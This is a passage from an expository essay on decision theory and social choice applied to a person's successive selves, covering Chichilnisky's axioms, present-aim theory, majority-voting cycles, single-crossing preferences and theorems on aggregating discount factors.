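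Very little of this applies directly to an ordinary life. Deleting a period from a finite life leaves a shorter one, so stationarity has to be restated before it applies. *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, by Millner and Heal, distinguishes stationarity from time consistency and from *time invariance*, which means that a ranking depends on how far away things are from the date of decision and not on the calendar. Stationarity and time invariance together imply time consistency, but a ranking can be time-consistent without them. Millner and Heal conclude that a group can avoid both dictators and reversals if it gives up time invariance.

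For example, a person could average the values that their selves at 20, 40 and 60 place on each whole life, using the same weights at every age. The person would never have a reason to reverse a plan, and no self would be a dictator. Pitis accepts something similar, describing the first-period dictator in such a case as a benevolent third party who represents everyone's preferences. So time consistency requires a person to follow the same ranking throughout life, but it need not be the ranking of any one self.

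Pitis also suggests *historical discounting*, a compromise between the first self and the present one. In each period, the decision is guided by a weighted average of the weights carried over from earlier periods, which get a share η, and the present self's own, which get the rest. At η = 1 the first self decides forever, and at η = 0 each present self decides alone. In Pitis's example, someone starts out like the procrastinator above but gradually comes to want play only once every ten periods. At η = 1 they play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.2 to the first self. At η = 0 they play for five periods before settling into the new pattern, which is worth 2.635 to the first self. At η = 0.9 they play once, work for 14 periods and then play every tenth period, which is worth 3.105. The first self gives up about 3% of the value it would get at η = 1, and the later selves get the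 pattern they want. A first self who cared intensely about the distant future would lose more.

### Chichilnisky's two bans

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky looked for a way to rank endless streams that gives neither the present nor the future complete control. Criticizing discounting, she observed in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996) that at 5% a year, preventing the loss of the world's entire output 200 years from now is worth about as much as an apartment. *What Is Sustainable Development?* (Chichilnisky 1997) applies her approach mainly to generations, but allows for agents who live forever and judge their own futures.

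Each period in a stream has a level of wellbeing between 0 and 1. A ranking is a *dictatorship of the present* if, whenever it places one stream above another, there is some date such that no changes to either stream after that date could alter their order. It is a *dictatorship of the future* if changes to any finite number of periods never affect the order. Chichilnisky's two axioms rule out both kinds of ranking.

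Discounting violates the first ban. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, all the years after the 44th can add at most $0.9^{44}/(1-0.9) \approx 0.097$. If one life is ahead by 0.1 at that point, the other cannot catch up, even with perfect happiness forever after. Judging streams by their long-run average violates the second ban, because any finite number of miserable early years has no effect on that average.

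Adding the two together satisfies both bans. Chichilnisky's formula for the value of a stream $a = (a_1, a_2, \dots)$ is

$$W(a) = \sum_{g=1}^{\infty} \lambda_g a_g + \varphi(a),$$

where the weights $\lambda_g$ are positive and have a finite sum, and $\varphi$ depends only on the long run. If the stream settles towards some level, for example, $\varphi$ can be that level. She proves that, given two technical conditions, every ranking that increases with each period's wellbeing and obeys both bans has this form.

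Unlike Arrow's dictator, these dictators are not single selves, and they can hardly arise in a finite life. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the sixty-year-old has about 13% of the twenty-year-old's weight, which can still tip a close decision. Chichilnisky's finite version lets the weights decline over time and adds an extra term for the last period. That term protects infinitely many periods in an endless stream, but in a human life it would favor only the person's last self, and it isn't obvious why that self should get a bonus that the self of ten years earlier does not.

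### The case for the present self

The best-known philosophical defence of following present wishes is Parfit's *present-aim theory*. In the simplest version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires they have when they act. A second version instead considers the desires they would have at that moment if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. A third, the critical version, adds that some desires are irrational and that rationality may require a person to have certain others.

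Present-aim theory can still take the future into account, because a present desire can be about later years. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. A present-aim theorist need not tell Erik to pay, since he may well already want something quieter for himself at ninety.

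In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues for a related two-part view about belief. *Synchronicity* holds that the attitudes someone ought to have at a time do not depend directly on their attitudes at other times. *Impartiality* holds that their beliefs about their own attitudes at other times play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Hedden thinks we can tell what each should believe from the evidence each has, without settling that question. He concludes that rational requirements should not depend on who is the same person as whom. He also argues that being rational means being sensible from one's own perspective, and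 that this perspective consists of one's present mental state.

Hedden extended the view to action and preference in a book. According to Lenman, the book rejects any requirement to keep one's basic preferences stable or to defer to the preferences one expects to have. The nobleman's wasted donations are then unfortunate but not irrational, because Hedden applies rational requirements to single actions, not sequences of them. He compares having stable intentions to having a good memory.

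A review of Hedden's book, *Reasons without Persons*, tests this on a student who wants to be a doctor one day, a journalist the next and then a biologist. Each course she chooses fits the degree she wants that day, but if she keeps switching she will never graduate. The reviewer doubts that Hedden can call her irrational at any moment, and suggests that what she lacks may be decisiveness. That seems a fair description, but under Hedden's theory none of the decisions that keep her from graduating is irrational.

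Hedden gives the present self less freedom than this suggests. According to Lenman, Hedden thinks only one set of basic preferences is rational for any given body of evidence. Two selves with the same evidence and different rankings can't both be rational, so the present self should adopt the right ranking, whatever it wants. Parfit's example of someone who doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays impressed Hedden. Such a person may satisfy their present desires perfectly, so Lenman thinks Hedden can't credibly accept the simple present-aim theory.

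Parfit (2001) later contrasted theories on which all practical reasons come from a person's desires or aims with *value-based* theories, on which they do not. If a value-based theory is right, a self has no special authority just because it is the present one. Burri (2022) illustrates this in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*. In the published version of Pettigrew's book, Fernando wants to give the money to charity, but once retired he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew favours binding him to charity because he thinks Fernando should give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to his present one. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same argument, she should lock in the portraits, but Burri thinks she could reasonably give her later values more weight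 because they are morally better.

Pettigrew objects that letting the present self decide alone would be a tyranny of the current self, which never lets a person outgrow the values they have now. Taken literally, that is too strong, because people's values change whether or not they plan for it, and the new self then decides. Some people also want to change. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. His present self can choose to spend time with a more light-hearted friend, which could bring about that change. The objection applies better to someone who is content with their values and turns down every job or friendship that might alter them.

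### The case for the first and the final self

An early self can start projects that take decades, and other people can rely on its promises if later selves keep them. But a person's first self is a small child, whom nobody proposes to put in charge. In practice, "first" means whichever self makes the commitment, so the policy needs a reason for choosing that date. If Blandine made the commitment in her band years, she has to join the band even though she no longer wants to be a musician. Pitis similarly objects that generations should not be stuck carrying out their ancestors' preferences. Early selves also know the least, and a twenty-year-old who ranks the farm last may never have lived on one.

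The final self has an advantage over earlier selves. Someone near death has usually tried more of the options and seen how their projects turned out. They can also look at their life as a whole, which matters on some accounts of what people aim for. Lenman, arguing against Hedden, suggests that for Hume the aim might be a life that stands up to one's own scrutiny, and that for Aristotle it is a settled state that no one can have for only a moment.

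Hindsight does not make the final self's preferences reliable, though. A person who never managed to leave the city may have learned to like it because they had no alternative. Illness, pain or medication can distort what the final self wants. Those preferences may also be only three weeks old, and it would be odd for them to overrule ones that lasted forty years. No one knows in advance which self will be the last, so a thirty-year-old who tries to follow this policy is mostly guessing.

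Asking the final self about pain raises a further problem. Parfit's hospital patient hopes that he had ten hours of agony yesterday, because otherwise he faces one hour today. If people on their deathbeds have similar preferences, they will rank a life with ten hours of agony at 30 above one with a single hour still to come. Following the final self would then mean accepting far more suffering early on to avoid a little at the end. To prevent this, we would have to ignore preferences that depend only on which hours are already over, and the final self's preferences would no longer settle the ranking on their own.

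### Ruler and ruled in one life

Part of the objection to political dictators does not apply when one self decides for the others, because the selves share a life. When a twenty-year-old saves for retirement, the same person goes without and later gets the pension.

Other parts of the objection still hold. The sixty-year-old never agreed to the twenty-year-old's decisions and cannot remove that younger self from office or get back the money it spent. The sixty-year-old also cannot protest to the younger self, because it is no longer there.

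It also matters who or what we take the agent to be. *Prudence and Perdurance* argues that persons, understood as extended through time, are not agents, because their temporal parts have opposite desires, so over a lifetime they both want and don't want many of the same things. If the parts are the agents, one agent decides and others live with the results, even though all of them belong to the same person. Hedden's Impartiality has a similar effect. If a person's expectations about their own wishes at sixty count only as much as their expectations about a stranger's wishes, they have no special reason to defer to their older self. But they also can't excuse harming that self by saying, as people usually do, that it's their own life.

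Present-self rule also differs from political dictatorship in that every self gets a turn. It resembles a series of leaders with short terms, who people often worry will run up debts for their successors. The twenty-year-old who moves to the city leaves the forty-year-old free to move to the coast, though the first move makes this harder. Fernando's retired self has no such freedom, because an earlier self made the only decision about the charity money.

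## Proofs about rankings: majority votes among successive selves

Majority voting gives every self one vote on each pair of options, so no self rules. In the running example, however, it produces the cycle we saw earlier:

| Vote | For the first place | For the second place | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| City or coast | 20 and 60 | 40 | city |
| Coast or farm | 20 and 40 | 60 | coast |
| Farm or city | 40 and 60 | 20 | farm |

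In each vote, a different pair of selves outvotes the third. *Complexities of Majority Voting* notes that a single majority is certain only when people face one issue with exactly two options.

The result therefore depends on the order of the comparisons. If the person compares two places and then compares the winner with the third, the third place always wins, so each self can get its favourite by leaving it until last. The self making the decision controls the order, as the chair does in a committee. A twenty-year-old who consults all three selves could still end up in the city without noticing that the order of the comparisons decided the result.

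A person whose selves' majority votes form a cycle may still stay with one option. As Roberts (2005) points out in *Condorcet Cycles?*, a cycle shows only that no option beats all the others, and leaves open what voters will do. In his model, three people with these three rankings vote in every period on whether to swap the current option for another drawn at random. Each gets 1 per period from their favourite, v from their second choice and 0 from their last, and discounts each further period by a factor of δ. They can settle on one option for good if v is above 1 − δ/2, which is 0.55 when δ = 0.9.

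Suppose they settle on the coast. The voter who ranks city, coast, farm then votes for the coast even against the city, because the city would soon lose to the farm. If v is below the threshold, they keep cycling through the three options. But all of Roberts's voters are present at every vote, whereas a twenty-year-old self can't cast a tactical vote forty years later.

### Options on a line

Now suppose the person must choose one number of hours to work each week throughout a career. Rankings are *single-peaked* if we can put the options on one line so that each self likes them less as they get further from its favourite in either direction. A self whose favourite is 40 hours prefers 45 to 50 and 35 to 30, but could rank 35 and 45 either way. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting has a winner when rankings are single-peaked.

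*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives a short proof that, with an odd number of selves, the middle self's favourite beats every other option. The selves are lined up by their favourite number of hours, from fewest to most, and h is the favourite of the self in the middle. Every self whose favourite is h or more prefers h to any smaller number, because h is either its favourite or lies between the smaller number and its favourite. These selves are more than half, so h beats every smaller number. The same argument in the other direction shows that h beats every larger number.

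The losing options don't form cycles either, provided no self is indifferent between two of them. Suppose majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one self, so some self prefers both C to A and A to B, and therefore ranks B last. By the same reasoning, some self ranks C last and some self ranks A last. But one of the three options lies between the other two on the line, and no self with a single peak can rank that option last.

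In the running example, the twenty-year-old ranks the farm last, the forty-year-old the city, and the sixty-year-old the coast, so no line fits all three rankings. In *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, Puppe and Slinko (2015) restate an older theorem about strict rankings: majority voting never produces a cycle, however many voters hold each ranking, if no three of the rankings in use order any three options the way these three selves do.

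### Drift in one direction

Black's proof lines the selves up by favourite, which may not match their order in time. The two orders do match if the favourite moves steadily in one direction through life. The majority winner is then the favourite of the self in the middle of the sequence. Here are the favourite working weeks of two people, in hours:

| | At 20 | At 30 | At 40 | At 50 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
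| Steady drift | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Drift that reverses | 30 | 50 | 55 | 40 | 20 |

For the first person, 40 hours wins, which is what they want at age 40. The second person wants to work more until age 40 and then less. From lowest to highest, their favourites are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 55 hours, so 40 hours wins again, but this time it is what they want at age 50. The forty-year-old's favourite, 55 hours, would lose to 50 by four votes to one. So a person whose wishes rise and then fall still has a majority winner, but can't find it by asking what they want at the midpoint of their life.

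An even number of selves may produce ties. If the first person also has a self at 70 who wants to work 10 hours, every number from 30 to 40 is unbeaten, and choosing among them requires something other than the vote.

Even when drift is steady, the majority is guaranteed to agree with the middle self only about which option ranks first. The table below adapts an example from Elkind and colleagues to weekly hours.

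| | At 20 | At 40 | At 60 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Second | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Third | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Fourth | 20 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The favourite falls from 50 hours to 40 to 30, and every self's ranking has a single peak. The forty-year-old's favourite, 40 hours, wins the majority vote, but no self ranks all the options as the majority does. If every employer offered either 20 hours or 50, the majority would choose 50, although the forty-year-old would choose 20.

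### Changing one's mind at most once

The forty-year-old loses that vote because the person changes their mind about whether 20 hours is better than 50, and later changes it back. If the person changes their mind about each pair of options at most once, the rankings are *single-crossing* in time. With any odd number of such selves, all with strict rankings, majority voting always gives the middle self's ranking, as we saw for three.

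Suppose there are 2k − 1 selves, so the middle one is number k, and that self prefers x to y. If the first and last selves both preferred y, the pair would have changed places twice. So at least one of them prefers x. Every self between that one and the middle must also prefer x, since otherwise the pair would again change places twice. So x gets at least k votes, which is a majority. The same holds for every pair, so the majority ranking is the middle self's ranking and can't contain a cycle.

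In the running example, coast and farm change places once, and so do city and farm. City and coast change places twice, because the person prefers the city at 20, the coast at 40 and the city again at 60. This second change makes the cycle possible. If the sixty-year-old ranked farm, coast, city instead, each pair would change places only once, and the majority ranking would be coast, farm, city, the same as the person's ranking at 40.

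Single crossing doesn't require the options to fit on a line. Suppose someone ranks city, coast, farm at 20; farm, city, coast at 40; and farm, coast, city at 60. Each place comes last once, so the rankings are not single-peaked, but no pair changes places twice, and the majority ranking matches the one at 40. Single-peaked rankings don't have to be single-crossing either, as the example with four working weeks shows. Of the two conditions, single crossing leads to the stronger conclusion.

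Puppe and Slinko show that a set of rankings must be single-crossing in some order if, in every odd-sized group drawn from it, some voter's ranking matches the majority's. The only exception is one special kind of set with exactly four rankings. Economists can often order voters by income, for example when the issue is a tax rate, while selves already come in order of age. If the selves' rankings are single-crossing only in some other order, majority voting still produces no cycle, but the self whose ranking prevails may not be the one in the middle of the life.

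The condition is demanding when applied to a whole life. Five options form ten pairs. Each pair can switch order only once, and every new ranking switches at least one pair, so the person can change their ranking at most ten times. More seriously, they can never return to a preference they have given up. Many people like living in the centre of a city when young, prefer somewhere quieter while they have children at home, and later want to move back.

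### Counting selves or counting years

If selves stand for equal stretches of time, a majority vote between two options picks the one the person prefers for longer. The result therefore depends on how long the person lives. If someone has single-crossing rankings and one self for each year from 20 to 60, the majority agrees with the self at 40. If they live to 80, the majority agrees with the self at 50, whose ranking may be different.

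Dividing a life more finely can change the winner because it changes each ranking's share of the votes. Suppose someone holds the running example's first ranking from 20 to 49, its second from 50 to 59 and its third from 60 to 69. One vote for each ranking gives a cycle. One vote for each year gives the first ranking 30 of the 50 votes, so the city wins. Even one extra vote can change the result. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, another voter with the same ranking as the first joins the cycle. In the running example, that would mean counting the person at 20 and at 30 as separate selves who agree. The city would then beat the coast and tie with the farm, so nothing would beat it.

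Counting years doesn't always end a cycle. In the earlier example, where the three rankings get 20, 20 and 1 votes, the city still beats the coast and the farm still beats the city, each by 21 to 20 because of the sixty-year-old's single vote. The coast still beats the farm, by 40 to 1, so the cycle is the same as it was with three selves.

Dividing a life into equal intervals at least gives a stable answer as the intervals get shorter, because each ranking's share of the votes approaches its share of the person's time. Someone who thinks of a life as a few distinct chapters may find this weighting by time arbitrary, since a year of drifting would count for as much as a year in which the person rethought everything.

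### More than one dimension

Working hours form a line, but most large decisions involve several things at once. Suppose the person can live anywhere on a map, and each self prefers places closer to its own favourite spot. The forty-year-old's favourite is 60 km east of the twenty-year-old's, and the sixty-year-old's is 80 km north of it. Now consider three homes. A is at the twenty-year-old's favourite spot, B is 38.4 km east and 28.8 km north of A, and C is 38.4 km due east of A. Their distances from the three favourites, in kilometres, are:

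| | Favourite at 20 | Favourite at 40 | Favourite at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Home B | 48 | 36 | 64 |
| Home C | 38.4 | 21.6 | 88.7 |

The selves at 40 and 60 vote for B over A, those at 20 and 40 vote for C over B, and those at 20 and 60 vote for A over C. These majority votes form a cycle.

No other spot on the map does better. The lines through each pair of favourites form a triangle, so no spot lies on all three. Any proposed home is therefore off at least one line, and moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both favourites the line joins, so those two selves will vote for the move. This always works unless the three favourites lie on one line, in which case the middle one wins.

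Charles Plott showed in 1967 that such cases require a special arrangement of voters. In essence, with an odd number of voters, an option is unbeaten only if it is one voter's favourite and the other voters balance in pairs on opposite sides of it. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when voters judge options by distance and there is no winner, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. A self that controls the agenda can then steer the votes to any point on the map, not just to its favourite of three places, and can even reach a point that all the selves think is far too remote.

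One response is to require more than a bare majority. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no option can get 64% of the votes against the average voter's favourite. This doesn't help a person with three selves, because any two of them cast 67% of the votes.

Another is to vote on each dimension separately. On the map, the favourites lie 0, 60 and 0 km east, and 0, 0 and 80 km north. The median is 0 both times, so the person chooses home A, although two of the three selves prefer B. List's *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* considers voters who give a separate ranking for each dimension, such as economic growth or employment. Even if the rankings within every dimension are single-peaked, any rule for combining them that gives an ordering and satisfies Pareto and independence makes one dimension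 dominant, and the others can only break ties. Someone who has always put family before money may accept that, but successive selves often disagree about such priorities.

### Votes on spending over time

A plan for spending money over several years has a dimension for every year. One might still expect a simple result if the voters differ only in patience, with the median discount factor prevailing. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that it doesn't. Their example has three voters with discount factors of 0, ½ and 1, who all value a unit of spending equally at the time they spend it. With specific amounts filled in, the three plans are:

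| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Value at 0 | Value at ½ | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level plan | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late plan | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early plan | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The late plan beats the level plan, the early plan beats the late plan, and the level plan beats the early plan. The voter with the median discount factor likes the level plan best, but the most patient and least patient voters both prefer the late plan to it. Both would give up spending in the second year, the impatient voter to get more at once and the patient voter to get a larger total.

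Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting produces a cycle among some plans whenever at least three voters value spending in the same way and no majority shares a discount factor. If a majority shares a discount factor, its members agree about every plan and always win. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), the published version, extends the conclusion from majority rule to non-dictatorial voting methods in general.

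The authors have in mind households, committees and people with several motives. To apply the theorem to successive selves, we must assume that patience changes with age and that every self values the plan from the same starting date. A sixty-year-old would have to discount from the date when the twenty-year-old starts spending, which isn't how people usually think about money they have already spent.

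The theorem also assumes a wide choice of plans. Suppose instead that the selves can choose only a fixed share of the remaining savings to spend each year, with no end date. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, a self with discount factor δ likes the share 1 − δ best, and its preferences have a single peak there. Selves with discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98 would choose 10%, 5% and 2%, and 5% wins by Black's theorem. The vote has a winner because the person has ruled out plans like the late one above, which the patient and impatient selves might both have preferred to the 5% plan.

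### Voting in one's head

Similar votes could take place within a single self. In *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, Feld and Grofman (1990) imagine someone with several perspectives at once, each with its own ideal point. The person prefers whichever of two options is closer to more of these points. If the three favourites on the map belonged to three perspectives of one forty-year-old, that person would prefer B to A, C to B and A to C.

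Feld and Grofman prove that such cycles can involve only options at fairly similar distances from a central point. They draw a circle around this point. For three ideal points, it is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle they form. An option loses a direct comparison with any other option that is closer to the centre by more than the circle's diameter. On the map, the circle has a radius of 20 km. Homes A, B and C are about 28, 20 and 27 km from its centre, so a cycle among them is possible. A home 70 km from the centre would lose to all three. McKelvey's result still holds, since a chain of votes can move outwards in smaller steps, but someone who compares a remote home directly with A, B or C will reject the remote one.

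Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, find the same paradox in choices between gambles and argue that circular preferences can be justified. Suppose gamble A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, with each gamble's three amounts equally likely. If the draws are independent, A pays more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, each with probability 5/9. Someone who always prefers the gamble more likely to pay more therefore has circular preferences, though all three pay 5 on average.

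Feld and Grofman also show that if every member of a group has preferences of the kind that internal voting produces, the group's majority preferences are of that kind too. So if each self in a life reaches its view by voting among its own perspectives, and the selves then vote among themselves, cycles still occur only among options at similar distances from some centre. A cycle can affect which of several similarly central homes the person ends up in, but a very remote home still can't beat a central one in a direct vote.

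## Proofs about discounting: why fair compromises change over time

A person could add up the values that their selves place on each plan instead of counting votes. This avoids cycles because the totals rank the plans from highest to lowest. But when the selves differ in patience, the plan with the highest total today may no longer have it when the time comes to act, even though no self has changed its mind.

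### Two models of discounting

*Exponential discounting* multiplies value by the same discount factor δ for each period of delay. If a plan gives $x_0$ now, $x_1$ next period and so on, it is worth

$$x_0 + \delta x_1 + \delta^2 x_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, 15 units next period are worth 12 now, so the person prefers them to 10 units now. Delaying both rewards equally multiplies their values by the same number, so the preference doesn't change.

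*Quasi-hyperbolic discounting* also multiplies everything after the present by an extra factor β, which is below 1:

$$x_0 + \beta(\delta x_1 + \delta^2 x_2 + \dots)$$

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, 15 units next period are worth 9.45 now, so the person takes 10 units now instead. If both rewards come one period later, the 10 units are worth 6.3 and the 15 units about 8.5. The person therefore plans to wait for the 15, but takes the 10 when it becomes available, much as Parfit changed his mind about the plaster.

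In *Decreasing Impatience*, Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021) measure impatience by the ratio of each period's weight to the previous period's. Under exponential discounting, this ratio is always δ. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, it is βδ between now and the next period, and δ after that. Someone with decreasing impatience who would wait from day 6 to day 7 for $110 instead of $100 would also wait from day 30 to day 31, but might not wait from today to tomorrow.

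### Constantine and Patience

Jackson and Yariv imagine a household of two people who both discount exponentially. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They value consumption equally at the time they enjoy it, and they choose the option with the higher sum of their discounted utilities.

| | Value to Constantine | Value to Patience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
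| 15 next period | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 10 next period | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 in two periods | 3.75 | 9.6 | 13.35 |

Constantine always prefers the 10 and Patience always prefers the 15. When the choice is immediate, Constantine would lose 2.5 by waiting and Patience would gain 2, so the household takes the 10. Moving both options back one period halves Constantine's loss to 1.25 but cuts Patience's gain only to 1.6, so the household plans to wait for the 15. When the next period arrives, the household adds up the values again from that date, gets 20 for the 10 and 19.5 for the 15, and takes the 10.

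They could prevent this by committing to the 15 in advance, which would raise the total by 0.35. But Constantine would be worse off, so someone who cares about the total has to make the commitment.

The household's joint impatience falls as the choice moves further into the future. The ratio of each period's weight to the previous period's is 0.65 for the next period, then about 0.68, then about 0.72, and it rises towards 0.8. Constantine's weights shrink faster than Patience's, so choices about the distant future depend almost entirely on Patience's preferences. The household waits for the 15 instead of taking the 10 a period earlier whenever the ratio is above 10/15, or about 0.67.

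Some mixtures reproduce the standard models exactly. Suppose 30% of the weight goes to someone who cares only about the present and 70% to someone with a discount factor of 0.9. A unit now counts in full, and a unit after t periods counts for $0.7 \times 0.9^t$, which is the quasi-hyperbolic model with the numbers used above. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Jackson and Yariv show, the average weight on a unit after t periods is

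$$\int_0^1 \delta^t\, d\delta = \frac{1}{1+t},$$

a formula known as *hyperbolic discounting*. A researcher who fitted one set of preferences to the average choices of such a population would find present bias, although every member is consistent.

Jackson and Yariv suggest that one person could be present-biased because several motives with different discount factors contribute to each decision. Chambers and colleagues prove a near converse, that under a mild technical condition, any pattern of decreasing impatience can arise as the prices in a market where every trader discounts exponentially. These results show that a conflict between consistent motives could explain present bias, but a single motive with quasi-hyperbolic discounting would lead to the same choices.

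### Why no compromise factor works

Constantine and Patience might try to avoid reversals by agreeing on one discount factor, such as the average, 0.65. Jackson and Yariv's theorem rules this out. Suppose that everyone discounts exponentially, each with a different discount factor, and that a smooth formula gives the group's value for every stream of consumption. If the formula respects unanimity and is time-consistent, it ranks streams exactly as one of the members does.

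They call a single ranking "time-consistent" if it meets two conditions adapted from the economist Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 work. The first is stationarity, which Ferejohn and Page also assumed. The second is that the order of two streams must not depend on periods in which the streams are identical. Koopmans proved that a continuous ranking that meets both conditions discounts exponentially, so the group needs a single discount factor. The remaining step is to show that this factor must belong to one of the members.

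Suppose the household uses 0.65, and someone offers it 41 extra units now and 100 extra in two periods, in return for 130 next period. The offer is worth

- 41 − 130 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.25 = 1 to Constantine,
- 41 − 130 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.64 = 1 to Patience, and
- 41 − 130 × 0.65 + 100 × 0.4225 = −1.25 at the household's factor.

Both members want to accept the offer, but the household's formula requires rejecting it, which violates unanimity. As in the votes on spending plans, impatient and patient people both accept a loss in the middle.

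The same method works for any group discount factor that no member has. The value of such an offer, plotted against the discount factor, is a U-shaped curve. We can choose the three amounts so that the curve is below zero only in an interval around the group's factor, narrow enough to exclude every member's factor. Every member then gains from an offer that the group rejects. So the group must use some member's discount factor. If members also differ in how they value consumption within a period, a longer version of the argument, using up to five periods, shows that the group must adopt that member's valuations too.

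The theorem holds only for choices among streams with at least three periods, because with two the average discount factor respects unanimity. Chambers and colleagues favour a geometric average for choices between single rewards on different dates. For Constantine and Patience this is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.63$, so 15 units next period are worth about 9.5 now. The household therefore takes the 10 at every date and never reverses a plan. But the three-period offer is worth about −1.2 at that factor, so the rule fails once the options include streams.

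The problem can also arise without adding values up. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, study rules that judge a plan by whichever discount factor makes it look worst, with penalties for factors that seem less plausible. In the version without penalties, each person's values can be scaled so that a constant stream of 1 is worth 1. Then 10 now is worth 5 to Constantine and 2 to Patience, so its lowest value is 2. The lowest value of 15 next period is 2.4, so the household waits. If both rewards are two periods further off, the lowest values are 1.25 for the 10 and about 0.94 for the 15, so the household plans to take the 10. When the time comes, it reverses that plan, this time in favour of waiting.

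The "dictator" in Jackson and Yariv's theorem may be fairly harmless, like the dictators in the single-profile theorems. For example, three selves could agree always to use the middle discount factor, which would make the self with that factor the dictator. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, calls this *ex post* dictatorship because a different group could have a different dictator.

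### Earlier results about groups

Stephen Marglin in 1963 and Martin Feldstein in 1964 noticed how hard it is to find one constant discount rate for a society whose members differ in patience. In *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) showed that when people divide a shared income efficiently, the group's discount rate at each moment is an average of the members' rates, weighted by how willing each member is to accept changes in consumption.

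For people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, these weights are proportional to what each person consumes. Suppose two such people have discount rates of 1% and 5% a year, share a constant income and start with equal consumption. In an efficient plan, the impatient person's consumption falls over time. After 50 years that person's share is about 12%, and the group's discount rate has fallen from 3% to about 1.5%. Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that everyone commits to the whole plan at the start.

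The impatient person's share keeps shrinking towards zero. Pakhnin finds this troubling, because in standard growth models even a tiny difference in patience eventually gives the most patient person almost everything. This can't happen to Constantine, because he shares all consumption with Patience, but his influence over distant choices shrinks in the same way.

In *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), Stéphane Zuber asks whether a group can ignore the past. If the group's ranking respects unanimity, is time-consistent and doesn't depend on history, it must be a weighted sum of the members' values, and those values must add up over time. For the ranking to be stationary as well, all members must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber gives each person a separate stream of consumption, while Jackson and Yariv use one shared stream. The shared stream is closer to the case of a single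 person, whose selves all rank the same life.

### Arrow's last theorem

In the last week of his life, Arrow described another impossibility theorem, motivated by environmental policy, to the economist Paul Milgrom. Milgrom (2024) gives a full model and a proof in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*.

In each period, the group observes the state of the world, such as the size of a fish stock, and takes an action. The state and the action determine how likely each possible next state is. A *policy* specifies an action, possibly chosen at random, for every state. It is *efficient* if, from every state, no alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The theorem is that if any state can follow any other and no two people share a discount factor, every efficient policy is the best possible policy for one person in the group.

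The proof is easiest to follow with Constantine and Patience.

1. An efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of their values. Suppose both weights are 1.
2. The part of the policy that applies from the next period onwards must also maximise that sum. Otherwise the household could improve the total by changing course then. Seen from today, those later values are multiplied by 0.5 for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience. Dividing both by 0.8 gives weights of 0.625 and 1.
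3. The policy depends only on the state, so it prescribes the same actions next period as it would if the household were starting afresh. It must therefore maximise the sum with weights of 0.625 and 1 as well.
4. Repeating the argument multiplies Constantine's weight by 0.625 each time. It is below 0.1 after five repetitions and below 0.01 after ten. In the limit only Patience counts, so the policy must be best for Patience.

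With more people, the dictator is the most patient person with a positive original weight. If several people share that person's discount factor, they decide jointly.

The second step compares the policy with plans that change course later. Milgrom defines policies as depending only on the state, but the proof works only if these date-dependent plans also count as alternatives. Otherwise a compromise can be efficient. Suppose there is just one state and the household has three options each period. Constantine's favourite is worth 1 to Constantine and 0 to Patience, Patience's favourite is worth 0 to Constantine and 1 to Patience, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to both. Choosing the compromise every period is efficient among policies that ignore the date, though it is neither person's favourite.

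A plan that depends on the date can be better for both Constantine and Patience than a permanent compromise. For example, the household could follow Constantine's wishes with a probability of 1% in the first period and be certain to follow Patience's ten periods later. Constantine would gain 0.001 at the start and lose about 0.0009 from the later change, while Patience would lose 0.009 and gain about 0.0107. A policy that ignores the date can't include such trades, so even a sensible permanent compromise wastes some value.

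The assumption that any state can follow any other means that the date can't be inferred from the state. Milgrom points out that if no state could recur, the policy could favour impatient people early and patient people later. He keeps the assumption partly because Arrow believed that the calendar date should not affect environmental policy. The assumption fits a life poorly, because a person's age is part of their state and nobody returns from 60 to 20. A policy for a life can therefore depend on the date by depending on age.

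### Changing the weights instead of the plan

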